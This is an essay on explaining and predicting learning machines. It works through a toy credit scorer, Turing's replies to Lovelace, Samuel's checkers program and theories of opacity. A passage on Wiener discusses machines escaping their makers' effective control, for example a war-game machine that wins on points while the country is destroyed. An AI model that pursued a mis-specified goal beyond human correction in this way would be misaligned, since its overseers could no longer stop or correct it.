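# Explaining and predicting the behaviour of learning machines

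## What a learning machine is, and how explaining it differs from predicting it

A learning machine is a computer program whose behaviour comes largely from adjustment to data or experience rather than from rules its makers wrote. Learning machines include spam filters, speech recognisers, many of the programs banks use to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and the language models behind chatbots. Engineers decide what the machine should be good at and supply examples, and a training procedure then sets the numbers that determine what the machine does.

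Since nobody writes those numbers down in advance, a learning machine raises two questions that the makers of an ordinary calculator rarely face. What would it take to explain to a person why the machine behaved as it did? And how far can its creators, the people who design, train and maintain it, predict what it will do? These questions are different, though they are easy to confuse. The British mathematician Alan Turing remarked in 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine may know little of what goes on inside it and still predict some of its behaviour. Philosophers of science have long argued over how closely explanation and prediction are related.

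### Writing a program and training one

Suppose a bank wants to automate its decisions on small loans. A programmer could write a rule that grants a loan if the applicant's income exceeds their debt by $20,000 and they have lived at the same address for two years. A person chose each number in that rule, so if an applicant complains, someone at the bank can find the line responsible and either justify it or admit it was a mistake.

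Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose a learning machine's general architecture, learning algorithm and data, but typically do not decide the values of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Zednik sees this loss of control as a drawback but also as an advantage, because training can produce solutions too subtle or too odd for a programmer to have thought of.

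A very small credit scorer is enough to show the difference. It has three inputs: income (x1) and debt (x2), both in tens of thousands of dollars, and years at the current address (x3). Two intermediate quantities, known as hidden units, combine the inputs, and the score combines the hidden units:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 - x2)
h2 = max(0, x2 - 2*x3)
score = h1 - h2
```

The bank grants a loan if the score is 2 or more. We can read h1 as the amount by which income exceeds debt, and h2 as a penalty for owing a lot after a recent move. But that reading comes from a human looking at the formulas, since the training procedure doesn't attach a meaning to either unit.

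Take an applicant with an income of $40,000, debts of $30,000 and one year at the address, or (4, 3, 1) for short. Then h1 = 4 - 3 = 1 and h2 = 3 - 2 = 1, so the score is 0 and the bank refuses.

Suppose (4, 3, 1) is a past customer who did repay, so the engineers add the case to the training data with a target score of 2. Training measures how wrong the current score is, commonly with the squared error, here (2 - 0)² = 4. It then reduces the error, usually by gradient descent. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) gives the rule for a single weight, which is to calculate how steeply the error changes as that weight changes, multiply this slope by a small number called the learning rate, and subtract the result from the weight.

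The two weights to adjust are the ones that multiply h1 and h2 in the score, at present 1 and -1. For the weight on h1 the slope is -2 × (target - score) × h1, which comes to -2 × 2 × 1 = -4. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight moves from 1 to 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. Since h2 is also 1, the slope for the other weight is the same, and that weight moves from -1 to -0.8. The applicant's score is now 1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4, and the squared error has dropped from 4 to 2.56. (Ordinary training would also adjust the weights inside h1 and h2 by the same rule. Leaving them alone keeps the sum short.)

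People chose the learning rate, the error measure, the example and its target, but not the new weights, 1.2 and -0.8, which came from the arithmetic. The training step can also change the bank's decisions about applicants who were not part of it. For example, someone with an income of $70,000 and debts of $30,000 who has only just moved in has h1 = 4 and h2 = 3. Under the old weights that person scores 1 and the bank refuses the loan. Under the new weights the score is 4.8 - 2.4 = 2.4 and the bank lends.

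The procedure repeats these steps over many examples. Engineers then test the machine on data that was not used in training. If it does well, they usually put it to use. Otherwise, they change settings such as the learning rate and train again. Nothing in this routine, as Stein and Raidl describe it, requires anyone to read the weights.

One could at least do so with the scorer. It has eight weights, including two that are zero, with three leading into each of its two hidden units and one leading out of each. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion weights, roughly 22 billion times as many, and some later models have more than a trillion. From here on, the scorer keeps its original output weights of 1 and -1.

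### Four things one might want explained

"Why does it do that?" is an ambiguous question, and a good answer to one version can be useless for another. Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum, and for learning machines it could be any of at least four things.

The narrowest thing to explain is a single output, such as the bank's refusal of (4, 3, 1). The arithmetic above is one possible explanation, whether or not it would satisfy the applicant.

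An auditor is more likely to ask about the general pattern, such as how the scorer treats people who have recently moved. The formulas show patterns that the single refusal does not. The score can never be higher than h1, so someone whose income exceeds their debt by less than $20,000 will not get a loan, however long they have lived at their address. And once x3 has reached half of x2, further years at the address make no difference. Philosophers of science have long distinguished explaining a single case from explaining a general pattern. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, separated the question of why an oar looks bent to someone in a rowing boat from the question of why light obeys the law of refraction.

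Another thing to explain is how training produced the weights. Stein and Raidl insist that failing to understand this is different from failing to understand the trained machine, and that it can happen even with full access to the process. Researchers can have the code, the data and every intermediate value of every weight, which together describe training completely, and still find it hard to predict even the rough effect of a decision such as how to draw the random starting weights. Stein and Raidl cite experiments by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio in which drawing these weights from two uniform distributions with different parameters led to differences in test error of up to 12%. Part of the difficulty is that adjusting one weight changes how others will be adjusted next. In the scorer, for example, the slope for any weight inside h1 contains the output weight on h1 as a factor.

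The course of training has regularities. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) followed three architectures through six training runs each, saving 73 snapshots per run, 1,314 in all. In every architecture, the models' predictions tracked the frequencies of very short word sequences early in training, and those of longer and longer sequences later. This finding is a useful description of what happens during training, but it doesn't explain why training takes that course.

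The last thing to explain is the appearance of a new ability. Engineers train a language model to predict the next word of a text, but it can also answer questions and, with a suitable prompt, produce something that looks like reasoning. Tracing every multiplication behind a correct answer would not explain why practice at predicting words produced a machine able to give it, or why the ability appeared at one stage of training and not before. In a related puzzle called grokking, a network fits its training examples early on and then, much later, rather suddenly begins to do well on examples it was not trained on. The little scorer will never show unexpected changes like these, so it cannot illustrate them.

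### Does explaining a thing amount to being able to predict it?

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim thought that explanation and prediction have the same logical form. On their account, an explanation is a deduction whose premises state particular conditions and at least one general law, all of them true, and whose conclusion describes the thing to be explained. Their opening example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly before it climbs because the glass warms and expands first, which makes more room inside. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. Anyone who had known those conditions and laws in advance could have deduced the drop. The difference between explaining and predicting is therefore "of a pragmatic character". When we explain, we already know that the event has occurred and look for the premises, while when we predict,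 we have the premises and derive the event before it occurs.

They concluded from this that an explanation is fully adequate only if someone who had the information in time could have used it to predict the event. By this standard, a tyre bursting at high speed does not fully explain why a car overturned, because nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone.

The thesis seems strangely easy to satisfy in the case of the credit scorer. If the applicant's three figures are the conditions and the scorer's formulas are the law, the refusal follows by deduction. But if such a deduction is all an explanation requires, printing out the weights of even the largest language model would explain its outputs, and hardly anyone who asks for an explanation would accept that. A defender of Hempel could reply that a formula describing one machine is not a law of nature. That may be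 right, but it is hard to assess because philosophers have never settled what makes a general statement a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* lists this among the unresolved problems for Hempel's model.

Other objections do not depend on what a law is. The best known concerns a barometer, and the philosopher Wesley Salmon retells it in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989). When a properly working barometer falls sharply, we can predict a storm. Even if this connection never failed, the falling barometer would not explain the storm, because atmospheric conditions cause both. Similarly, sailors before Newton could predict the tides from the position and phase of the moon but could not explain them.

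It is easy to make predictions of this sort about learning machines. A clerk might notice that the scorer nearly always leads to a refusal for people who rent by the week. The clerk may become very good at guessing outcomes, although rental terms are not among the inputs. Weekly renters tend to have moved recently, and their refusals result from what h2 computes. One can also deduce a fact from something that does not explain it. For example, one can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the height of the sun, but the shadow is not the reason for the pole's height. Likewise, someone who knows that an applicant has debts of 3, one year at the address and a score of 0 can work out that the income must be 4, but the score does not explain the income.

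Some predictions seem to need no law. In Salmon's example, he tries quite a number of tasteless figs from a tree and warns a friend that the next will be tasteless too. People who test a learning machine on thousands of cases and then vouch for its performance on the next one reason in much the same way. Salmon reports that Hempel himself came to regard it as an open question whether every sound prediction could serve as an explanation.

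The other half of the thesis, that every adequate explanation could have been a prediction, is harder to refute. The standard counterexample is paresis, a late form of syphilis that strikes only people whose syphilis has gone untreated, and only about a quarter of them. The right forecast for any such patient is therefore that paresis will not develop. If it does, doctors explain it by the untreated syphilis, so the explanation becomes available only afterwards. Hempel answered that prior infection alone no more explains the paresis than buying a ticket explains winning a lottery. Salmon thinks the case counts against the thesis when it covers statistical explanations, but not when it is limited to strict deductions. For deductions the thesis is close to trivial, because anyone who had premises that entail the event could have derived it.

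For learning machines, that "if" is the main difficulty. The scorer's weights and inputs strictly determine its output, so in principle every explanation of a refusal could have been a forecast. But researchers often find out what needs explaining only when it happens. Grokking was surprising on the orthodox view of how training works, and researchers tried to explain it only after they had observed it. Someone with the right premises could have predicted it, but that is little help to a company deciding whether to release its next model.

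Heather Douglas proposed a looser connection in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009). Explanations may be causal, mechanical or of some other form, and they need not be deductions, but we should judge their strength by the new, testable predictions they generate. This standard rules out some explanations even in the toy case. Suppose the bank tells applicant (4, 3, 1) that the problem was the recent move. That sounds plausible, and a natural prediction from it is that a settled applicant with the same finances would get the loan. But with ten years at the address, h2 falls to 0, the score rises to 1, and the bank still refuses. The clerk's theory about weekly rent does worse, because changing only the rental terms would not change the score at all. Both accounts fail when we use them to predict what would happen if something were different, and someone with a good record of guessing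 ordinary cases might never have tested them that way.

There are five competing views of what an explanation of a learning machine has to supply. The first is that the obstacle is opacity, meaning that someone does not know the elements of the process that matter, and that explaining the machine means making those elements known. The second is that an explanation answers a particular person's question, so an applicant and an engineer may need different ones. The third is that the parts and steps that produce the behaviour explain it, whoever is asking. The fourth is that a machine can be explained much as people explain one another, by the goals and reasons that make sense of its behaviour. The fifth is that, for many purposes, a tested record of reliability can serve in place of an explanation.

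## The early dispute: can a maker foresee what a machine will do?

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She warned readers not to expect original ideas from the engine: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." Later writers often added "only" to this sentence, which turns it into a claim about every possible computer, including those that learn. If a machine can do only what its makers know how to order, it seems to follow that the makers know what it will do.

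In 1949 the physicist Douglas Hartree took the remark to describe only the machines of Lovelace's day. In his view, it left open whether someone might build electronic equipment with a kind of conditioned reflex, which could serve as a basis for learning. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, agreed and added that Babbage's Analytical Engine was a universal computer, meaning that with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could imitate any other digital machine. So if any digital machine can learn, Babbage's engine could have learned too. Lovelace had no evidence of this, and Turing didn't blame her for not claiming it.

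### Turing's replies to Lovelace

One version of Lovelace's objection holds that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing answered that machines surprised him "with great frequency" because he hurried his calculations of what they would do and took risks, such as assuming that the voltage at one point would be the same as at another. By the time he had done the experiment, he had forgotten the assumption, so the result surprised him.

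Turing thought that people who deny that machines can surprise us are assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences, a mistake he considered common among philosophers and mathematicians. A puzzle from later in his paper illustrates the mistake. The task is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The question completely determines the answer, yet most people have to try several numbers before they get to 81. A program determines its output in the same way, but working it out may take millions of steps.

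Turing also pointed out that digital machines are in one respect unusually easy to predict, because they do not magnify small errors. In the physical world, by contrast, moving an electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Someone who has the table of a digital machine's states, and knows its inputs, can calculate everything it will do, or have another computer do so. But the computer at Manchester, where Turing worked, had about 10^50,000 possible states. Nobody can survey a table that large, so in practice one has to follow the machine step by step.

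Turing also based a challenge on the Manchester computer. He had written a program for it that used only 1,000 units of storage and, given a sixteen-figure number, replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies, even over a thousand years, to predict the reply to an untried number. Anyone who tried would probably fail. At one reply every two seconds, a thousand years would yield about 16 billion replies, covering roughly one in 600,000 of the possible inputs. Unless those replies showed a pattern, an observer could not predict the rest.

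Turing used this example to answer people who argued that human beings cannot be machines because no complete set of rules governs what they do. His point was that laws of behaviour can exist even though observers fail to find them. The example shows that watching a machine from outside may not be enough to predict it, even when the program is small and learns nothing. Turing himself had the program and could have worked out any reply with a pencil, so the example doesn't show that a maker who has the code faces the same difficulty.

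The maker loses much of this advantage with learning machines. Turing proposed building a machine that resembled a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. A punishment would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward would make it more likely. He had tried this on one machine and taught it a few things, but he said his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

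Turing wrote that a programmer in ordinary computing tries to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment, which is difficult. The teacher of a learning machine has no such picture but can still predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. Turing expected this to be most true late in the education of a machine whose starting design was well tried, but he did not say why. Presumably a teacher who has already taught several machines of the same design can predict roughly how the next will turn out from how the earlier ones did, without knowing what happens inside.

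Turing also addressed the apparent paradox that learning changes a machine's rules, even though those rules should already describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. In the credit scorer, gradient descent is the permanent rule and the weights are the temporary ones. So in a sense a learning machine always follows its makers' instructions, but those instructions specify how it should change.

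### Why researchers wanted machines that learn

In *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, a history of early machine learning, Mendon-Plasek (2023) argues that some researchers of the 1950s wanted learning precisely for problems where they could not have written the rules. In these problems, the causes were unknown, the evidence was contradictory, or nobody could define the task. Handwriting was a favourite example of Oliver Selfridge, an American pioneer of pattern recognition. People write the letter A in many different ways, and the same mark can be the letter O in one place and a zero in another. Selfridge argued in 1955 that a program able to pick out what was significant might make good decisions even if the programmer did not adequately understand them.

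Anthony Oettinger, a new Harvard graduate visiting Cambridge, had already written two programs that show the contrast. One searched for articles in simulated shops and remembered where it had found them. It followed its instructions within a narrow range. The other had no set task. It took in a number and gave out another, and a trainer then entered a third to signal approval or disapproval. Random fluctuations let the program make mistakes, and so try new responses, while old habits slowly faded. Oettinger thought that watching such a program from outside was a poor way to judge it, because further trials could refute a supposed pattern but never prove it. He could also look at the equations, because he had written them. The results disappointed him, and Mendon-Plasek remarks that associating some numbers with others bore little resemblance to shopping.

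Andrew and Kathleen Booth, who built computers in London, had another motive. In a paper written after a visit to Princeton in 1947, they argued that people were too slow to control the faster machines expected soon, so the machines would have to exercise some judgement of their own. In their 1953 textbook they went further and imagined machines producing "completely new ideas not deducible from known data", though they expected this to be extremely rare and to depend on random processes. A machine's makers could not have foreseen such an idea by reasoning from what they knew. For these researchers, unforeseen behaviour was part of the attraction. But they were describing hopes more than results, and the decade's best evidence came from a more cautious project.

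### A checkers program that beat its author

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, spent years of his spare time teaching a computer to play checkers. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that could learn to play better than he could in 8 or 10 hours of machine time.

The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. Each score, like the credit scorer's, was a weighted sum of features, in this case features of the board. One feature counted the kings on eight central squares, and another counted empty squares with three or more pieces around them. The program then worked backwards from the scored positions to a best move, assuming that it would always pick the move with the highest score and its opponent the one with the lowest.

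Samuel gave the program a list of 38 features, of which it used 16 at a time. He did not specify how much each one mattered or whether it was good or bad. He also told the program that having more pieces than the opponent is good, and never let learning change this. If he had told it the opposite, it would have learned to play give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, better and better.

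To learn these things, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Beta kept the same weights throughout a game, while Alpha adjusted its weights after each move. A score based on looking ahead is usually more reliable than a score of the board as it stands, so Alpha compared the score it had given the board a move earlier with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, so Alpha gave more weight to the features that had raised the old score and less to those that had lowered it. If the new score was lower, Alpha did the reverse.

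The program adjusted the weights indirectly. For each feature it kept a running figure between -1 and 1, which recorded how often the feature had pointed in the same direction as these corrections. Suppose the figure is 0.2 early in training, when each new case counts for one sixteenth. An agreement moves it a sixteenth of the way towards 1, to 0.25, and a disagreement moves it the same fraction of the way towards -1, to 0.125. Features with higher figures got larger weights, and the weights were always powers of 2. Features that came last too often went to the bottom of a reserve list. When Alpha won, Beta took over its weights. After Alpha had lost three times, the program usually set Alpha's most important weight to zero, in case Alpha was stuck.

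At first the learning was erratic. During the first 28 games, at least 20 different features held the top place, and two of them returned to it with the opposite sign, so what had counted as an advantage now counted as a drawback. Samuel found some of the causes, including bad moves by the opponent, which often misled the program, and new features that gained large weights on too little evidence. The learning became much steadier after he changed the procedure.

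Samuel published the leading weights as they stood after 42 games and 1,039 sets of adjustments. The weight for kings in the centre was 2^16, or 65,536, while the weight for holding two key squares in the back row was 2^6, or 64. He could read these numbers and had written the rule that produced them, but he had not chosen any of them and could not have said before training what they would be.

By 1964 Samuel's checkers program was beating him consistently, according to *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune*. Samuel insisted that it used no technique unknown to people. It won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported great improvement from a new scoring method that used tables instead of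 a weighted sum, but the program still could not outplay the masters.

The new method also had weaknesses that Samuel had not foreseen. In *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), an epilogue to the project, he recalled believing that the tables had cured the main defects and that a longer period of learning would make the program vastly superior. Then players well below master level found its limitations and led it into kinds of play where it did very badly. Access to every number in the tables had evidently not made these weaknesses obvious to Samuel, yet a few opponents with the right habits found them by playing, without seeing the numbers.

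### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, thought the checkers program had alarming implications. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular view that machines can produce only what people have put into them. He argued that a machine that could defeat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours had escaped the programmer's "completely effective control". He saw originality in its tactics and even in the weights it arrived at.

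Wiener's main argument is about speed and does not depend on originality. He conceded that people may eventually understand the behaviour of any machine they can build, but argued that this could take them longer than the machine needs to act, possibly generations longer. Human criticism of the machine "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compared this to driving, where a car may hit a wall before the driver has reacted to seeing it.

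Samuel's figures support Wiener on this point. His program needed 7.5 milliseconds to score a position and 1.5 to make the move leading to it, so it could examine some 3,300 positions in the roughly 30 seconds it took over a move. A person who needed a minute for each position would take about 55 hours to reproduce a single move, and nearly a year of full-time work to reproduce the program's 34 moves in an average game. A person could understand every step of the calculation but could not finish it in time to predict the program's next move during a game.

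Wiener argued that being able to switch the machine off is no use unless people know that they should. He compared people who lack this knowledge to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he receives no information about the position of his limbs. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximise production. The owner may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In his most serious example, a machine learns to conduct nuclear war by playing war games. If the game's rules for winning differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even if the country does not survive.

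The bottle factory is a weaker example than the others. The owner would not need to understand the machine or keep up with its calculations, because a weekly sales report would be enough warning. Some of the danger Wiener described comes from poor monitoring rather than speed. The war machine is harder to deal with, because the first clear sign of trouble might be the disaster itself.

Samuel replied in *Science* the same year. In the central passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that unless it malfunctions "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He held that any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's, or derive from them by rules the programmer specified. Anyone who thinks otherwise, he argued, must believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion. Newspapers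 covered the dispute, and Samuel mentions Wiener by name ("Wiener, to the contrary") in the version of his reply quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*.

This is a surprisingly weak answer to Wiener's main argument. The owner of the bottle factory ordered maximum production and got it, so everything that came out had been put in. Wiener advised making quite sure that the purpose put into a machine is the one people really desire, which makes sense only if machines do pursue what people put into them. The passage on genies and intentions doesn't address his point about time.

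Burck reports a better argument from Samuel, who held that people need at least a higher order of understanding to instruct a machine in some kind of intelligence than to duplicate that intelligence themselves. If so, makers would always understand more than their machines could do, and would stay in control. Samuel (1962) was therefore confident, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that the field was "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

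Samuel's own checkers work counts against this. He admitted that he had been unable to define some of the concepts experts seemed to use, that he had discovered some useful features more or less by accident, and that apparently no one knew enough about checkers to draw up a proper set of features. Yet his program beat him. He did understand the learning procedure very well, and perhaps that is all he meant, but then his argument does not show that a maker will understand what the machine goes on to learn.

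Samuel recognised one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He thought building a reasonable copy was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. Burck estimated that the parts would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents per cell and 1 cent per connection, but his own figures of 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each give only about $10 billion. Engineers have since built networks with more than a trillion weights, roughly the number of connections Burck assumed. This counts against Samuel's expectation that progress of this kind would come only as fast as people's understanding of thinking improved. It doesn't show that he was wrong about copying brains, because a weight is far simpler than a living connection and modern estimates of the number of connections in the brain are much higher.

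He did not soften his criticism after Wiener died in 1964. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and that events had shown these fears to be largely unjustified. His verdict is fair as a description of what computers had done by 1981, but very few of those computers learned anything, and none was in charge of a nuclear war. In the same comments, he criticised an earlier, more complacent paper by Wiener for underrating computers, but granted that nobody in 1952 could have foreseen how they would develop.

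### "Only what they are programmed to do"

Other researchers accepted Samuel's premise but thought little followed from it. In a well-known rejoinder, one of them called the statement that computers can do only what they are programmed to do "intuitively obvious, indubitably true", but denied that it had any of the implications people usually draw. Creative Computing's *Can Computers Think?* (1977) reprints the passage and credits it to "a well-known researcher". People generally attribute it to Herbert Simon, the economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence. There is some evidence for this, because in 1964 Burck ascribed two distinctive phrases from the passage to Simon and his colleague Allen Newell. Simon may have written it alone or with Newell.

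The rejoinder compares computers with people. People can think, learn and create because of a program that comes from their biology and changes through experience. If a computer ever does these things, it will also be because of a program, one that makes its behaviour depend heavily on its surroundings and corrects its own failures. A programmed machine therefore need not be rigid. Samuel would have rejected the comparison, since he thought it reduced the human will to an illusion, but the conclusion about machines does not depend on the claim about people.

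The article in Creative Computing, which draws on the introduction to the 1963 collection *Computers and Thought*, then denies that programmers can accurately predict what their programs will do. They can write general instructions for adapting to circumstances, but this does not mean they can grasp the results after millions of operations. Turing had made much the same point about consequences. The article adds that the program interacts with its task environment. Even a programmer with unlimited patience could not calculate in advance how Samuel's program would play against a stranger, because the programmer would need to know the stranger's moves.

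Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, extended the worry to programs that do not learn. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he described large systems that teams of programmers had assembled and patched over many years. By the time an organisation depended on such a system, many of its programmers had left, and no single person or small team understood how it worked. Still, someone had written each line for a reason that they might remember or have noted down, whereas nobody had a reason for making the weight on central kings 65,536 rather than 32,768.

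### Origin, understanding and foresight

Much of the dispute comes from treating three claims as one. The claim about origin is that whatever a machine does comes from what people put into it. The claim about understanding is that people can work out how the machine produces its behaviour. The claim about foresight is that they can know what it will do early enough to act on that knowledge. Lovelace's remark seems to assert all three when people quote it with an added "only", but any of them can be true without the others.

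Wiener and Samuel disagree most sharply about whether a machine can originate anything, but this is where they disagree least about the facts. Both could accept that Samuel defined the feature for central kings and wrote the rule for adjusting its weight, and that the games then determined the weight's value. Wiener would call that value original, while Samuel would say it followed from the programmer's instructions, and it is hard to think of an observation that would settle the matter. Origin also differs from predictability. In self-play even the opponent was Samuel's own program, so everything that came out depended on what he had put in, yet he didn't know what would come out. Conversely, the text on a photocopier's pages comes from its users, but the manufacturer's engineers have no trouble predicting what the copier will do with it. Origin matters for deciding whom to blame when a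 machine does harm, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone could have foreseen the harm.

Wiener and Samuel disagreed less about understanding than their tone suggests. Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they could build. Samuel thought people had to understand a kind of intelligence before they could build it into a machine. They disagreed about whether understanding has to come before building, and on that the evidence favours Wiener. Samuel's program came to play checkers better than he did, and Selfridge wanted learning programs for tasks that nobody could define.

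The serious disagreement is about foresight, and it is hard to resolve because the disputants had different predictions in mind. Samuel expected Alpha to win a smaller share of its games as it improved, since Beta kept inheriting Alpha's best weights, and he saw some sign of this. He did not foresee which features would prove most important, or that after 28 games the program would still be unable to win a certain ending with two kings against one. One can also be confident that a strong chess program will find a good move without knowing which move, a point the philosopher Daniel Dennett later used. Turing was right that a teacher can predict "to some extent", but the phrase leaves open which things the teacher can predict, how reliably and how far ahead. Wiener's argument required only that makers sometimes fail to foresee something important. To answer it, Samuel would have had to show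 that makers reliably foresee the dangerous cases.

Nobody in the dispute tried to measure how well makers can predict their machines, as creators of language models have since begun to do. The nearest thing to a public test was a set of forecasts Simon made in 1957, including that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Burck found him still confident in 1964, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. Simon was forecasting what future machines would be able to do, though, so his error is little evidence of how well the maker of a particular machine can predict its next move.

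## The view that the obstacle is the machine's opacity

Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, register about 600 million collisions a second, and computers discard all but about 100. Creel reports in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that physicists considered using deep learning, which uses networks with many layers of hidden units, for this job. The new programs were faster, but nobody could reconstruct why they kept one collision and discarded another, and some physicists called the change "a nightmare".

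These people were experts, and nobody was hiding the program from them. A natural conclusion is that the problem is in the machine, and that explaining it means removing whatever makes it opaque. On this view, a better-educated audience or clearer writing would not help.

The case for this view is strong, because even full access to a large network's weights does not explain its outputs. Creel adds that some leading accounts of scientific explanation require identifying a system's parts and how they affect one another, which a record of inputs and outputs does not do. Opacity also makes errors harder to find. Scientists often cannot check a computer's result except by examining how the computer produced it, and at the collider a discarded collision cannot be recovered.

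### Opaque to whom?

The most cited definition of opacity comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). The paper calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly those that matter for justifying or understanding the result. A process is essentially opaque to an agent if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

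By the weaker definition, opacity is not a property of the machine alone. The credit scorer is opaque to an applicant who receives only a refusal, and transparent to the engineer who has the formulas. If the bank publishes the formulas next week, it may stop being opaque to the applicant too, although the scorer will not have changed. Even the list of relevant elements can differ from person to person. In Humphreys's example, one reader of a mathematical proof needs a certain step in order to accept the theorem, while another finds the step too trivial to count. (Zednik starts from this dependence on the agent and arrives at a different view of explanation.)

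Essential opacity also depends on the agent, although it looks more like a fact about the machine. Humphreys thought that the computations in most simulations were too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. But the definition includes the words "given the nature of X", where X is the agent, and Greif takes these words seriously in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. On his reading, a process is essentially opaque only to the extent that particular agents have no realistic way around their own limits, so a different kind of agent might have no difficulty with it.

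Opacity can also end without any change in human nature, because it depends partly on how much mathematics we know. Humphreys considers models whose equations a computer can solve only numerically, and grants that if mathematicians found an exact solution, the step from model to application would no longer be opaque.

Creel thinks speed does not matter to opacity, because even the simplest sum on a modern computer happens too fast to follow but is still easy to check afterwards. In a paraphrase of Humphreys on the blog Crooked Timber (2026), speed does matter, because a process is opaque if the person responsible cannot inspect its steps soon enough to make a decision. Opacity then becomes a trade-off between the value of the output and the effort of checking it, and other people's minds are often opaque in the same sense. Wiener would have preferred this version, but Creel's seems better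 for explanation, since people usually ask for explanations after the event.

Opacity may still be partly a property of the machine. A 300-kilogram stone is too heavy for one person to lift. "Too heavy" relates the stone to people, but the stone's mass is still the reason almost no one could lift it. Similarly, a network can have features, such as billions of weights that all affect one another, that no unaided human mind could understand. This version of the view is consistent with the point about agents, but it is weaker than it sounds. People move heavy stones with cranes, and this view leaves open whether better tools could make networks understandable.

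A stronger version of this view is that some machines would remain opaque whatever tools people had. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) distinguish opacity in practice, where there are too many weights and connections to go through, from opacity in principle, where no human is in a position to understand the system. They think nearly all machines trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. Their evidence for opacity in practice is good, but their reasons for opacity in principle are less convincing. One reason is that the relevant mathematics may not be known yet, but that describes a temporary state. Another is that the machine sets part of its own program without a person necessarily overseeing it, but this is equally true of the credit scorer, whose resulting program anyone can read.

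### What is hidden, and what would reveal it

Whether a remedy for opacity works depends on what is missing and who lacks it. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity. First, companies and governments keep their programs secret. Second, most people lack the skill to read a program even when they are allowed to see it. Third, a network optimises over a huge number of quantities at once, which does not match the way people reason.

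Disclosure to the public or to an inspector would deal with secrecy, and training or expert help would deal with lack of skill, but neither would have helped the physicists at the collider. Only the mismatch supports the view that the machine itself is the obstacle, but people can easily pass off secrecy or lack of skill as the same problem. A bank that tells an applicant its algorithm is a black box may mean that nobody understands the algorithm, or only that the bank does not want to explain it.

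Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency for people who have both access and skill. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, that is, the general rules by which it turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how the written code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

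The last of these is easy to overlook. Suppose the applicant who was refused as (4, 3, 1) really earns $60,000, and a clerk typed 4 instead of 6. With the right figure, h1 is 3, h2 is 1, the score is 2 and the bank lends. Someone who studied only the formulas and the code would not find the reason for this refusal. They would also need a log of what went into the machine.

Programs that learn nothing can lack functional transparency too. Creel's example is climate models, which scientists assemble from separate models of oceans, clouds, ice and vegetation. To make the parts work together, they add local fixes that have no basis in theory, and these can change what the whole program computes, so that it no longer matches its description. Learning machines add a further complication because they involve two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that results from it. The computer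 scientist Zachary Lipton uses "algorithmic transparency" for an understanding of the first algorithm. He also asks whether a person could work through the whole trained model, and whether each of its parts has an intuitive meaning. The scorer does well on both tests, while a large language model fails the first test completely.

The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes how a network adjusts itself to data from what it has learned from them. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) includes a case that shows why this matters. A network may sort medical images into cancer and non-cancer with high accuracy by relying on non-medical information that someone accidentally left in the images. An engineer could know exactly how training changed every weight and not realise this. To find out what a network has learned, people must connect quantities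 inside it with things in the world, which in this case takes expertise in tumours as well as networks.

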